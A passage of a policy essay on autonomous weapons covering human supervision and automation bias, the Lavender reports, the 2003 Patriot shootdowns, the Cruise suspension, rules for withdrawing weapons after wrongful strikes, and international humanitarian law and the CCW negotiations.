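Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon uses lethal force. Commanders could waive the rule, and it would not apply to defences that must react faster. Five seconds is just over half the time the F-15E crew had. A minimum would prevent the most rushed decisions, but it would not ensure that the supervisor has useful information about the situation or is watching only one weapon.

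The supervisor may see a camera frame with a box around an object, the word "tank" and a score of 0.98, but not why the network chose that label. If the object is a smudge 15 pixels wide, the supervisor may be unable to check the label and have to rely on the score. UNIDIR's *Safety, Unintentional Risk and Accidents in the Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2016) warns that automated systems are most likely to surprise their users when they act without immediate instructions, give little feedback about what they will do next, and behave in ways the users only partly understand. According to the report, people who oversee autonomous weapons can expect to face all three problems.

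Popular Science points out that if tests show a recogniser confuses trees with people, soldiers know to look for that error. They have no such warning about an error that never appeared in a test.

*Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (Wood and Rebera, 2026) describes a hypothetical case in which supervision works. Recognition software flags an unarmed person as a threat, and a security officer reviews the video, sees no weapon and prevents an attack. In an autonomous weapon, the same error could have led directly to a strike. The example assumes that the video clearly shows the person is unarmed, and that the officer has time to watch it and is willing to overrule the software.

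Supervision also needs a working radio link. Americans for Responsible Innovation observes that jamming is the strongest military reason for autonomy, and that it also prevents anyone from calling off a mistaken attack. The Pentagon's directive requires that semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms not select new targets by themselves when they lose contact. This precaution is sound, but it lets an enemy stop the weapon by jamming the link. A commander may also break contact deliberately, because radio silence can preserve surprise, as UNIDIR notes. The Russian V2U and the AI version of the Molniya appear to have no control link, so nobody can supervise them after launch.

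### Why people approve wrong answers

Even a supervisor with a clear picture and enough time may accept a machine's wrong answer because of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output and not look for evidence against it. UNIDIR notes that this bias has contributed to accidents in fields from aviation to medicine. Spazian, Holland Michel and Anand (2021), in *UNIDIR on Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a summary of the institute's research, warn that backup measures can also weaken operators' oversight. A person who believes that another program has already checked the target has less reason to check it again.

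Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested how people respond to such advice in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), an experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants judged whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile, saw advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm, and could then change their answer. Horowitz and Kahn also varied how thoroughly the adviser was said to have been trained and tested.

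People with the least knowledge of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. This suggests that a short introductory course could leave soldiers more trusting than no course at all. The difficulty of the task and how the adviser's competence was described also mattered. But the participants were members of the public looking at images on a screen, and trained operators who expect to be held responsible for a death may behave differently.

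Colin Holbrook and colleagues found a stronger effect in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). They briefly showed civilian volunteers a series of images marked as enemies or civilians, then asked them to identify one and decide whether to fire a simulated missile. A robot then gave advice that was in fact random. When the robot disagreed, the volunteers reversed their decision in most cases (about two-thirds in one of the two experiments). The advice lowered their accuracy from about 70 per cent to about 50 per cent. Because the images disappeared before the volunteers answered, the experiment resembles a hurried decision from memory more than a review of live video.

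A supervisor who misses most individual errors could still stop a repeated one. Suppose each of the 1,000 weapons in a fleet makes the same mistake, and a reviewer catches only one wrong target in ten. The chance of missing the first 22 errors in a row is only about 10 per cent. If the army stopped using the recogniser after one catch, this reviewer would usually prevent the other 978 wrongful strikes. This is the best argument for keeping a person involved in each attack. But it assumes that the misses are independent, and a reviewer who cannot tell a harvester from a tank in a thermal image will miss every harvester.

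Wood and Rebera accept that a person's presence does not guarantee control, but argue that armies can reduce the problem by training soldiers' practical judgement. They regard judgement as a resource that can run out. If they are right, an army should limit how many targets one person reviews in a shift, which would sacrifice some of the speed that made the software attractive.

### The reports about Lavender

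The most detailed public account of hurried review in a war concerns Lavender, the Israeli decision-support system. The account is evidence about how people review a machine's proposals, not about how autonomous weapons behave. In April 2024 the journalist Yuval Abraham published an investigation in +972 Magazine and Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the Gaza war. They spoke anonymously and said they had first-hand experience of using AI to generate targets.

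According to the officers, Lavender marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants during the first weeks of the war. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred names by hand and judged that about 90 per cent were correct. The army then approved wide use of the lists. Officers did not have to examine the underlying intelligence or find out why the software had marked someone. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was a man.

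At 20 seconds each, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours. Confirming the target's sex would catch some errors, but not those the officers described most fully. They said that Lavender sometimes marked police and civil defence workers because their communication patterns resembled those of militants. It also marked men who shared a militant's name and nickname, and people using a phone that had once been a militant's. The errors with police and civil defence workers are especially relevant to common-cause failure, because one misleading pattern can put many members of the same group on a list.

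If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. This figure is not an estimate of wrongful deaths, because the army did not attack everyone on the list, and strikes on the right person also killed others. The officers said the army often attacked suspects at home and, in the early weeks, allowed up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant. A more accurate database would not have changed these decisions about whom and how to attack.

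On this account, the main obstacle was that the army knew the error rate from the sample and treated it as acceptable. A reviewer who caught one wrong name would have removed it, but would have had little reason to expect the army to stop using the list. A poor reviewer offers protection against repeated errors only if someone halts the strikes once the reviewer catches the first one.

The Israeli army rejected this description. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed militants whom it may attack. It also said that its rules require analysts to examine each target independently and verify that an attack would comply with international law and the army's own directives.

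The statement about the rules and the officers' account of their own work could both be true, since soldiers under pressure do not always follow the rules. The two sides contradict each other more directly on what Lavender does and whether officers were allowed to rely on its lists. Six officers gave similar accounts, which is substantial evidence that review was hurried in at least some units. The 10 per cent figure is weaker evidence, because it comes from an internal check that the army has not published, and outsiders cannot tell how the staff decided who was a militant.

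## When should a weapon be withdrawn after an incident?

No public account describes an army withdrawing a learned autonomous weapon because it misidentified a target. The precedents come from older weapons without machine learning. The best documented is the Patriot, the US Army's main ground-based defence against ballistic missiles and aircraft. A Patriot battery's computer classifies the objects on its radar by programmed criteria, such as flight path. Someone must authorise each launch in semi-automatic mode, but in automatic mode the battery fires unless someone stops it. During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriots shot down two friendly aircraft in less than two weeks, killing the three people aboard.

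### The Patriot shootdowns

On the night of 22 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. A Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile (a weapon that homes in on radars) heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew sent an electronic IFF ("identification friend or foe") query, which a friendly aircraft should answer automatically. They got no reply and fired, killing the Tornado's pilot, Kevin Main, and its navigator, David Williams.

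The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the eight contributory factors that the Royal Air Force's board of inquiry found. The computer's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just the threat from Iraq. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, probably a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew lacked a full picture of the air traffic. The board also criticised training that taught crews to fire early and trust the system. If the battery's crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

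US Central Command gave a narrower explanation. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that the command attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed identification friend or foe (IFF) system and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules. An army that accepted only this explanation would have fixed IFF faults in its aircraft and left the Patriot computer's broad criteria for identifying threats unchanged.

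Two days after the Tornado was lost, an American F-16 pilot received a warning that a radar had targeted his aircraft. According to a press account in the AI Incident Database, he assumed the radar was Iraqi and fired a missile at it. The radar belonged to a Patriot battery, and nobody was hurt.

As a safeguard, commanders had meanwhile put the launchers on standby while keeping the batteries in automatic mode, so that nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready. John Hawley, an Army psychologist who studied the shootdowns for the service, describes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) how this failed on 2 April. Radar interference made the system report a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare, but because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's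 seeker searched for the missile and found a US Navy F/A-18 instead, and the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died.

Central Command's summary of its investigation describes a deliberate launch. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that two batteries and a command centre all mistook White's aircraft for a missile. Each one's report made the others more confident, and the command centre ordered two launches. The accounts conflict on whether anyone meant to fire, but in both, people trusted a wrong classification. Agreement between two batteries is also weak confirmation if the same cause can make both wrong.

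The Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, then barred them from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. Ballistic missiles often arrive too quickly for a unit to get permission, so Hawley thinks the order effectively took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, no more Iraqi missiles came.

Patriot nevertheless stayed in service. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, judged its missile defence a substantial success because Patriots had engaged nine Iraqi missiles and destroyed at least eight. The board blamed the shootdowns on unreliable IFF, poor data links and largely automatic operation, which suited heavy missile attacks but not skies full of friendly aircraft. It recommended giving operators more control and maintaining the Patriots while a successor was developed. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile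 System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) listed satellite radio links, better classification software and revised tactics among the improvements.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) reports that errors like those of 2003 were still "all-too-frequent" when the Army tested Patriot's revised software, and that the request to release the software to units mostly ignored these errors. Under a later Army manual quoted by Brookings, crews may engage aircraft only in manual mode but typically engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles in automatic mode. That rule alone would not have saved either aircraft shot down in 2003, because in both cases the system had reported a missile.

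### Other withdrawals, real and rumoured

The US Navy gave up one self-guided weapon without any publicly known wrongful strike. The anti-ship version of the Tomahawk cruise missile flew to a distant patch of sea and used its own radar to search for a ship. According to a 2016 article in the U.S. Naval Institute magazine *Naval History*, the fleet could not yet identify and target ships several hundred miles away. A fast ship could also travel a long way while the missile was in flight. Seaforces Online's *RGM-109 Tomahawk UGM TLAM* reports that the missiles were withdrawn in 1994 and converted for attacks on land. The Navy was therefore willing to retire a weapon over doubts about identification, but it gave up little by doing so, because the Soviet fleet was no longer a threat and the missiles had another use.

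On 12 October 2007, an Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun killed nine soldiers during an exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa. An early report, the Mail & Guardian's *Female officer tried to stop deadly cannon* (2007), described a "wildly swinging, computerised" gun that fired hundreds of shells until its magazine was empty. Writers on autonomous weapons still cite this version. According to the Mail & Guardian's *Lohatla gun tragedy followed technical repairs* (2007), the defence minister told parliament four days after the accident that the burst had lasted an eighth of a second, which is too short for any such gun to fire hundreds of shells.

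*Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht, 2008) reports that a military board of inquiry and a police investigation both blamed a mechanical error and ruled out software. A part connecting the hand-operated controls to the gearbox that turns the gun had broken. Semono reported in the Mail & Guardian in January 2008 that investigators had learned of an earlier pin failure on a similar gun in another country. The accident is therefore poor evidence about software, but it is a good reason to tell every user of a weapon when one unit fails.

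The story of the SWORDS robots has even less basis in fact. US soldiers in Iraq steered these small tracked vehicles and fired their machine guns by remote control. In April 2008, Popular Mechanics reported an Army official's remark that a robot's gun had moved when it was not supposed to. Websites soon claimed that the robots had turned on their own troops and that the Army had pulled them out of Iraq. The magazine followed up and found that the robots were still there. The Army knew of three unintended movements, all in testing before the deployment and none involving a shot. It attributed them to a loose wire, a broken solder joint and an overheated motor on a slope.

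### What one wrongful strike proves

A single incident can be strong evidence against a weapon, depending on how often the army has used it and what the army believed beforehand. Suppose an army thinks it 90 per cent likely that a weapon errs once in 10,000 engagements and 10 per cent likely that it errs once in 100. In its first 50 engagements, the weapon makes one wrongful strike. If its error rate is p, the chance of exactly one error in 50 independent engagements is

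50 × p × (1 − p)^49

This is about 0.5 per cent for the lower rate and 30.6 per cent for the higher one. Bayes' rule weights each figure by the army's initial belief:

P(1 in 100, given the error) = (0.1 × 0.306) / (0.1 × 0.306 + 0.9 × 0.005) ≈ 0.87

After the incident, the army should think it about 87 per cent likely that it has the worse weapon. Before the incident, it should have expected a wrongful strike about once in 920 engagements, and now it should expect one about once in 115. These figures depend on the assumptions.

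| Initial belief that the rate is 1 in 100 | What the army observes | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 error in 50 engagements | 87% |
| 1% | 1 error in 50 engagements | 38% |
| 10% | 1 error in 5,000 engagements | practically 0% |
| 10%, and only one error in five comes to light | 1 known error in 50 engagements | 91% |

In the last row the incident counts for more, because the other 49 engagements are less reassuring when most errors stay hidden.

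An eightfold rise in the expected error rate is a good reason to suspend the weapon, at least in the setting where the error occurred. If all 50 engagements took place in snow, the calculation estimates the error rate in snow. It is much weaker evidence about the same weapon on the open sea, and weaker still about another maker's weapon with a different network and different training images. To conclude that learned weapons as a class are unsafe, we would need similar failures across many designs, or a reason to expect them in all such designs.

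People can also choose a denominator that suits them. Hawley notes that two of the 11 Patriot engagements by US units hit friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 per cent. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so Patriots shot down roughly one aircraft per 20,500 sorties. A crew can use the first rate to judge how far to trust the system when it recommends a launch. The second is closer to the risk a pilot ran on each flight, but it can look reassuring even when nearly a fifth of engagements are mistakes.

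### How California suspended Cruise

A regulator made a decision of this kind in 2023 about Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary that ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her. The taxi stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about six metres. Engineers hired by Cruise later found that the taxi's software had wrongly classified the crash as a side impact, and so had moved the taxi out of traffic instead of keeping it still.

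On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars, mainly because it said the cars were unsafe for the public and Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had shown it video of the collision but not of the dragging, which it learned about from another agency. Cruise maintained that it had shown the whole video. A law firm Cruise hired concluded that staff had tried to play all of it but a poor internet connection had interfered, and that they had not pointed out the dragging.

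The suspension was narrow: Cruise could still test cars with a human driver aboard, and its competitor Waymo kept its permits. The department had taken a milder step in August, when it asked Cruise to halve its fleet after a taxi collided with a fire engine. After the suspension, Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and updated the software in 950 cars. It never reopened its driverless taxi service, which General Motors stopped funding in December 2024.

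California could act within about three weeks because it issued the permits, the crash happened on a public street and the car recorded it. An army investigating its own drone after a strike in enemy territory has none of these advantages, so it would have to create substitutes in advance.

### What a withdrawal rule needs

An army should decide what will trigger a suspension before the weapon enters service. A reasonable trigger would be credible evidence that the weapon attacked, or began to attack, something outside its target profile. UNIDIR distinguishes failures, in which a system does not perform as intended, from accidents, in which a failure harms people the system was not meant to harm. The trigger should cover both, because a drone that dives at an ambulance and misses has the same fault as one that hits it.

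The Patriot's history supports a broad trigger for withdrawal, one that includes near misses and failed tests. Hawley mentions anecdotal reports of near misses with friendly aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War, and operational tests before 2003 had shown that the system misclassified targets. Philip Coyle, a former Pentagon testing chief, said in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) that joint tests had revealed trouble telling friend from foe as far back as the early 1990s. *Machine Failing* (2024) traces the shootdowns and other military accidents to how the armed forces buy and develop software. If the test results had triggered restrictions, the Army might have dealt with the fault before anyone died.

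A weapon should be suspended before investigators know the cause of the incident. New Lines Magazine's *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* discusses the loss of three F-15s and leaves open whether a Kuwaiti fighter or a Patriot battery shot them down. A commander in that position could restrict both for a few days, then lift the restriction on whichever had not shot them down. But if people put the wrong kind of object in the target profile, as Russian planners seem to have done with petrol stations, suspending the recogniser does not address the error, and the inquiry should turn to those people.

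Investigators then need records. The Tornado inquiry had the aircraft's data recorder, the wreckage and witness statements from both countries. For a learned weapon, investigators would need at least the exact version of the network, the threshold, the last camera frames, and the label and score for each frame. One uncompressed frame of 640 by 640 grey values is about 0.4 megabytes, so a drone with a working radio could send several before impact. If the drone has no working radio, its army could at best archive the network and fly some copies with a recorder in place of the warhead. An army that cannot reconstruct any of its strikes should find it harder to justify keeping the weapon in service, since it could not tell whether the trigger for withdrawal had been met.

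The investigator should not report to the unit that uses the weapon, the office that bought it or the manufacturer. South Africa had the police investigate alongside the military board, according to the South African Government's *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (2007). Britain had a strong reason to look for causes beyond the Tornado's transponder, because it had lost two airmen. When the victims are enemy civilians, nobody inside the army has that incentive, so the law has to make the investigator independent.

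After a suspension, the burden of proof should fall on those who want to return the weapon to service. Americans for Responsible Innovation makes a similar case for new weapons in *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), arguing that once a system is in the field, the conditions for overseeing it are largely fixed. In the example above, about 410 further encounters without an error, in the same conditions, would bring the chance that the weapon is the worse one back down from 87 to 10 per cent. But this calculation assumes that the weapon can have only two possible error rates. A weapon that errs once in 1,000 encounters would complete 410 without an error about two times in three. An army that wants to claim an error rate below 1 in 10,000 still needs some 30,000 trials without an error, and they must include the conditions of the incident.

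After an incident, the manufacturer will usually retrain the network and present it as fixed. The suspension should then apply to the new version until it passes the required trials, and the old version's clean record should not count in the new version's favour. Otherwise a manufacturer could escape a suspension by changing the version number and still advertise thousands of successful missions by a different network. This rule would make updates slower and more expensive, which matters when the enemy changes its camouflage every week. An army could exempt changes that only restrict the weapon, such as a smaller permitted area. A higher confidence threshold would still need at least a quick test, because it can change which target a drone picks.

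### Objections in wartime

Armies keep the details of their failures secret, because an enemy who learns that a recogniser fails in snow will attack in snow. After the Patriot shootdowns, Riggs (2004) complained in *Blue On Blue* that the Army's inquiry had hidden the circumstances of White's death. Central Command took more than 20 months to release its summary. In South Africa, an opposition party demanded the release of a completed report that the armed forces would explain to the defence minister only in person, according to Politicsweb's *Release Lohatlha Report*.

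Secrecy makes it harder for outsiders to check a withdrawal, but it does not prevent one. The Defense Science Board classified its full report and published a summary that named the main faults. In December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down one friendly F/A-18 and narrowly missed another. The US Navy released an investigation of the incident less than a year later, according to Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* (2025). An investigator with a security clearance could see everything immediately, and the public could see a summary later. People on the opposing side would still have little reason to believe that summary.

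Withdrawal can also remove a defence that people need. If commanders had shut down every Patriot after one shot down the Tornado, the remaining Iraqi missiles might have got through. This objection is strong against total withdrawal but weaker against restricting how or where the weapon is used. Patriot crews could have kept engaging ballistic missiles while a person checked every supposed anti-radiation missile. Hawley accepts near-autonomous operation against a mass missile attack because it would overwhelm human operators. Restrictions can also fail, as the standby order did, so crews have to rehearse them.

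A commander with no substitute for the weapon could be allowed to override the suspension for a fixed period, in writing, with a copy to the investigator. In the example, the commander would know that 100 more engagements would probably cause about one wrongful strike, and could weigh that against the attack the weapon is supposed to stop. An override is harder to justify for an attack drone that hunts vehicles, because an army can often send a piloted drone instead or postpone the strike.

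Finally, an enemy could provoke incidents to get a weapon withdrawn. It might paint buses so that the recogniser classifies them as tanks, or fake the wreckage of a strike that never happened. Scharre lists manipulation by an enemy among the possible causes of mass failure in autonomous weapons. If the painted buses do deceive the recogniser, the army should suspend the weapon wherever the enemy can use the trick, because the passengers are in the same danger whoever did the painting. Good logs are the best protection against faked strikes, since they can show that no drone was there. Without logs, the army would have to believe every such claim or ignore them all. Until investigators have checked a claim, the suspension can be short and limited to one area, which leaves the enemy little to gain.

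## Does existing law forbid an unpredictable weapon, and what are states negotiating?

Existing law already forbids many uses of a weapon whose behaviour nobody can predict, but no treaty mentions learned autonomous weapons or sets a permitted error rate. The relevant rules are part of international humanitarian law (IHL), which governs conduct in armed conflict, and most of them appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions. The United States, Israel and Türkiye have not joined the protocol, but its core rules on attacks still bind them as customary law, which arises from what states consistently do and accept as obligatory. States disagree about what those rules require when nobody can predict which objects a recogniser will accept as targets.

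### Distinction and precautions

Article 48 requires armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct operations only against combatants and military objectives. If the imaginary tank-hunting drone strikes a harvester, that alone does not prove a breach, because the rule concerns what people direct attacks at, and most lawyers accept that a soldier can make a reasonable mistake without breaking it. But the user of an autonomous weapon chooses a target profile, an area and a period rather than a particular object, so a lawyer has to judge those choices.

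The ICRC concludes that armies may use autonomous weapons only against targets whose legal status will probably stay the same between activation and strike. A tank is a military objective by nature, but a bus is one only while it serves the military. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) gives the example of a bus that carries soldiers but returns to civilian use before the strike. Because the bus looks the same throughout, better object recognition would not detect the change.

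Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks, including attacks with a weapon that people cannot direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they cannot limit as the Protocol requires. Whether an attack is indiscriminate can depend on where the weapon is used. Take the recogniser that wrongly accepted 1 per cent of non-military vehicles. Over the town where one vehicle in a thousand was military, about ten out of eleven of its strikes would hit non-military vehicles, and it is hard to see how anyone could call such an attack directed at a military objective. Where half the vehicles are military, about one strike in a hundred would hit a non-military vehicle.

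Under the same article, an attack is unlawful if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Commanders cannot make this comparison without some estimate of the harm, and they may have no basis for an estimate when a learned weapon operates in unfamiliar conditions.

Article 57 requires people who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the targets are military, and to choose weapons and methods that minimise civilian harm. They must also cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian. If a drone has no radio, nobody can see such evidence or cancel the attack after launch.

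The ICRC deals with this by treating the attack as beginning when a person activates the weapon. The commander must then assess beforehand every strike the weapon could make, across the whole area and period in which it operates, and allow for foreseeable changes such as civilians returning to a village. The ICRC acknowledges that lawyers disagree about when an attack begins, but a treaty on mines likewise applies several rules on attacks from the moment soldiers lay the mine. The ICRC's reading also makes practical sense, because if the attack began only when the software picked a target, nobody would be making the legal assessment at the time the rules required it.

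The duty to choose a less harmful weapon can also favour a learned weapon. A drone that usually finds a tank in a wood may endanger fewer people than a salvo of unguided rockets fired into the same wood. But if a piloted drone were available and could do the job equally well, the commander would find it harder to justify using a drone that nobody could call off.

### Legal review of new weapons

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each state reviews its own weapons and need not publish the result. Only a minority of states are known to have a standing review procedure. The United States has not joined the Protocol but reviews its weapons as a matter of policy.

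Reviewers of a new rifle can test a sample and expect the next rifle to behave the same way. For a learned weapon, they need to know how often the recogniser makes mistakes in the conditions where the army expects to use it, and testers can establish that only for conditions they have sampled. Reviewers could still approve the weapon for the open sea and forbid its use near towns, which would give the operating envelope legal force within the army.

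Updates are harder to fit into this procedure because the article does not specify how large a change makes an approved weapon a new one. A retrained network can make errors that the old one did not, but a full review after every retraining would be impractical for Ukrainian developers who update their modules between missions. Reviewers could instead approve in advance a set of tests that each new version must pass, and review the weapon again when its targets or surroundings change.

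### Is an opaque weapon indiscriminate by nature?

The ICRC argues that some learned weapons are unlawful wherever an army uses them. A weapon is indiscriminate by nature if people cannot direct it at a specific military objective or cannot limit its effects as the law requires. The ICRC says that someone who cannot understand, predict or explain a weapon's output is in effect firing blind. It also concludes that complex swarms that rely on machine learning would probably be indiscriminate by nature, because people could predict the swarms' behaviour only as probabilities.

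Under the narrower test in the US Department of Defense's *Law of War Manual*, a weapon is inherently indiscriminate only if nobody could use it in line with the principles of distinction and proportionality. The manual contains no general ban on autonomy in weapons and treats the rules on attacks as obligations on people. On this view, lawyers should mostly ask whether a particular use was lawful.

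Suppose a drone identifies warships reliably at sea but often confuses vehicles in towns. It passes the American test because it has a lawful use. The ICRC's test requires a weapon to be capable of lawful use in all normal or expected circumstances, so the drone passes if the army bought it to attack ships but fails if the army bought it to attack vehicles generally. Both views forbid sending it over a town. They differ more over whether an army may own the drone and trust commanders to keep it at sea.

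The ICRC's argument is strongest for a weapon whose error rate in the conditions of use is unknown. It is weaker where the ICRC requires explanation as well as prediction. A commander may know from thousands of relevant trials how often a recogniser errs without being able to explain any single answer, and Article 51 does not mention explanation. An explanation can still be good evidence of how the recogniser will perform in conditions outside the tests, for example if it shows that the network relies on the field behind the tank.

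### Artillery also misses

Armies have always used weapons whose behaviour they know only as probabilities. Suppose a gun is accurate enough that half its shells land within 100 metres of the aiming point. If the shells scatter equally in all directions in the usual bell-shaped pattern, the chance that one lands more than r metres away is

P(miss by more than r) = 2^(−(r/100)²)

This gives about 6 per cent at 200 metres and 0.2 per cent at 300. Real shells scatter more along the line of fire than across it, and a crew can enter the wrong coordinates, but the commander still knows roughly where the danger lies and can check who is there. A circle with a radius of 300 metres covers about 0.28 square kilometres.

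A drone that searches a 10-by-10-kilometre square can make its mistake anywhere in 100 square kilometres, an area about 350 times as large. The mistake is most likely to be a strike on an object that its network misclassifies as a tank, and nobody can map those objects beforehand. Artillery is therefore a good precedent only for tolerating errors whose size people can estimate. However, a gun firing on old coordinates in a crowded city may endanger more people than a drone confined to an empty road.

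Courts have ruled on how widely a weapon scatters, but not on misidentification by a learned recogniser. In May 1995, Croatian Serb forces fired Orkan rockets at Zagreb from about 50 kilometres away. In 2007, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted their leader, Milan Martić, and held that the rockets could not hit specific targets at that distance and were an indiscriminate weapon. The judges relied on both the rocket's design and the distance, so each side in the present dispute can cite the ruling.

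The same tribunal tried to set a numerical limit on error in the case of the Croatian general Ante Gotovina. In 2011 the trial judges treated shells that landed more than 200 metres from a military target as evidence of unlawful shelling. The appeal judges found no basis for that figure and overturned the convictions in 2012. A court would probably find it no easier to choose a permitted false-positive rate for a drone, especially since the harm from any given rate depends on how many civilians are nearby.

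### Who answers for an unintended misidentification?

A commander who deliberately sends a weapon against civilians commits a war crime, no matter who or what picks the individual targets. A commander who launches a weapon over a town knowing that it cannot tell buses from tanks may also be committing one, although courts differ on how much recklessness is enough. If the planners of the Zaporizhzhia strike chose propane tanks at a petrol station as the target, as seems likely, unpredictable software would not excuse them.

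Holding anyone criminally responsible is harder when a properly tested drone makes an error that nobody foresaw. The International Criminal Court's treaty generally requires intent and knowledge. It also makes commanders liable for crimes by their subordinates, but a drone is not a subordinate and does not commit crimes.

Launching many weapons complicates the question of what a commander knows. If a commander launches 1,000 munitions that each have an independent 1 per cent chance of error, the chance that none goes wrong is about 0.004 per cent. The commander is practically certain that some strikes will hit the wrong objects but doesn't know which. The treaties do not settle how to classify those strikes. Lawyers could treat them as expected civilian harm and weigh that harm against the military advantage, as they do with stray shells, or they could object that a bus is not incidental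 damage when a munition selects it as the target.

Developers are liable if they knowingly help to commit a crime, but an honest mistake in choosing training images would not meet that standard. Victims could try to sue the manufacturer. In the United States, though, a 1988 Supreme Court ruling gives military contractors a defence if they followed reasonably precise government specifications and warned of dangers they knew about.

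The state is the most promising defendant. Under Article 91 of the Protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must compensate for violations if the case demands it. Victims don't have to show that any individual had criminal intent, but they still have to show a violation, and a reasonable mistake may not be one. Foreign courts usually cannot hear the case, because states have immunity for the acts of their armed forces.

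The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that such weapons leave nobody who can fairly be blamed, because programmers cannot foresee what a learning machine will do, commanders cannot control it, and punishing the machine would be pointless. He concluded that using them would be wrong. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, also lists the erosion of accountability among the dangers.

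In 2013 the military lawyer Michael Schmitt replied to such arguments that somebody is responsible even if no person controls a particular engagement, because people program the weapon and decide to field it. The ICRC wants new rules, but it agrees that people decide to launch the weapon and stay accountable for judging whether the attack is lawful. Critics of the responsibility gap can also point out that honest mistakes have always gone unpunished. For example, US Central Command found that the crew of the Patriot, which did not use a neural network, had followed the rules when they shot down the British Tornado.

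Sparrow's argument is convincing only for errors that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. A commander who uses a weapon in snow when its recognition system was never tested there can foresee that it may fail, even without knowing which object it will hit, and could be held responsible for taking that risk. Unforeseeable errors still leave a gap in criminal punishment, which learned weapons may widen because more of their errors will occur without anyone having been careless. Making states pay would address this gap better than looking for someone to imprison. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof argued for holding states liable for serious violations involving autonomous weapons even if nobody acted intentionally or recklessly. States have not adopted this proposal.

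### From "possible measures" to elements of an instrument

States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict mines and incendiary weapons and ban blinding lasers. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

At the December 2021 review conference, most of the states present wanted to start negotiating binding rules. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021), Russia, the United States, India and Israel were mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference agreed only to "consider proposals and elaborate" possible measures over ten days of meetings in 2022. An American proposal for a voluntary code of conduct attracted little support.

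In 2023 the parties gave a group of governmental experts the more specific task of formulating by consensus "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, so the phrase let both camps take part. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired 30 days of formal meetings over three years and kept a running draft, known as the rolling text.

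The December version of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) prohibits using lethal autonomous weapons if their effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited" as IHL requires in the circumstances. States had provisionally agreed to that sentence, but nothing was final until they had agreed on everything. The same draft would have prohibited weapons from significantly changing their own mission parameters without human intervention, including by learning in the field.

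By July 2026 the draft also required these weapons to be predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable, as the ICRC notes. Traceable means people can reconstruct afterwards how the weapon came to attack. The ICRC thought that these four requirements and the ban on effects nobody can anticipate together put the existing law on indiscriminate weapons into practice, and it urged states to keep them all.

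### What disappeared in September

In den Bosch circulated a revised draft on 3 September 2026, with a day and a half left. South Korea and Canada were ready to accept it, and Switzerland called it the minimum. United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), a transcript produced by speech-recognition software, records him saying that some delegations did not regard the terms in the paragraph on predictability as agreed terms of IHL or as having a shared meaning. He had tried to keep the terms by explaining what each one required.

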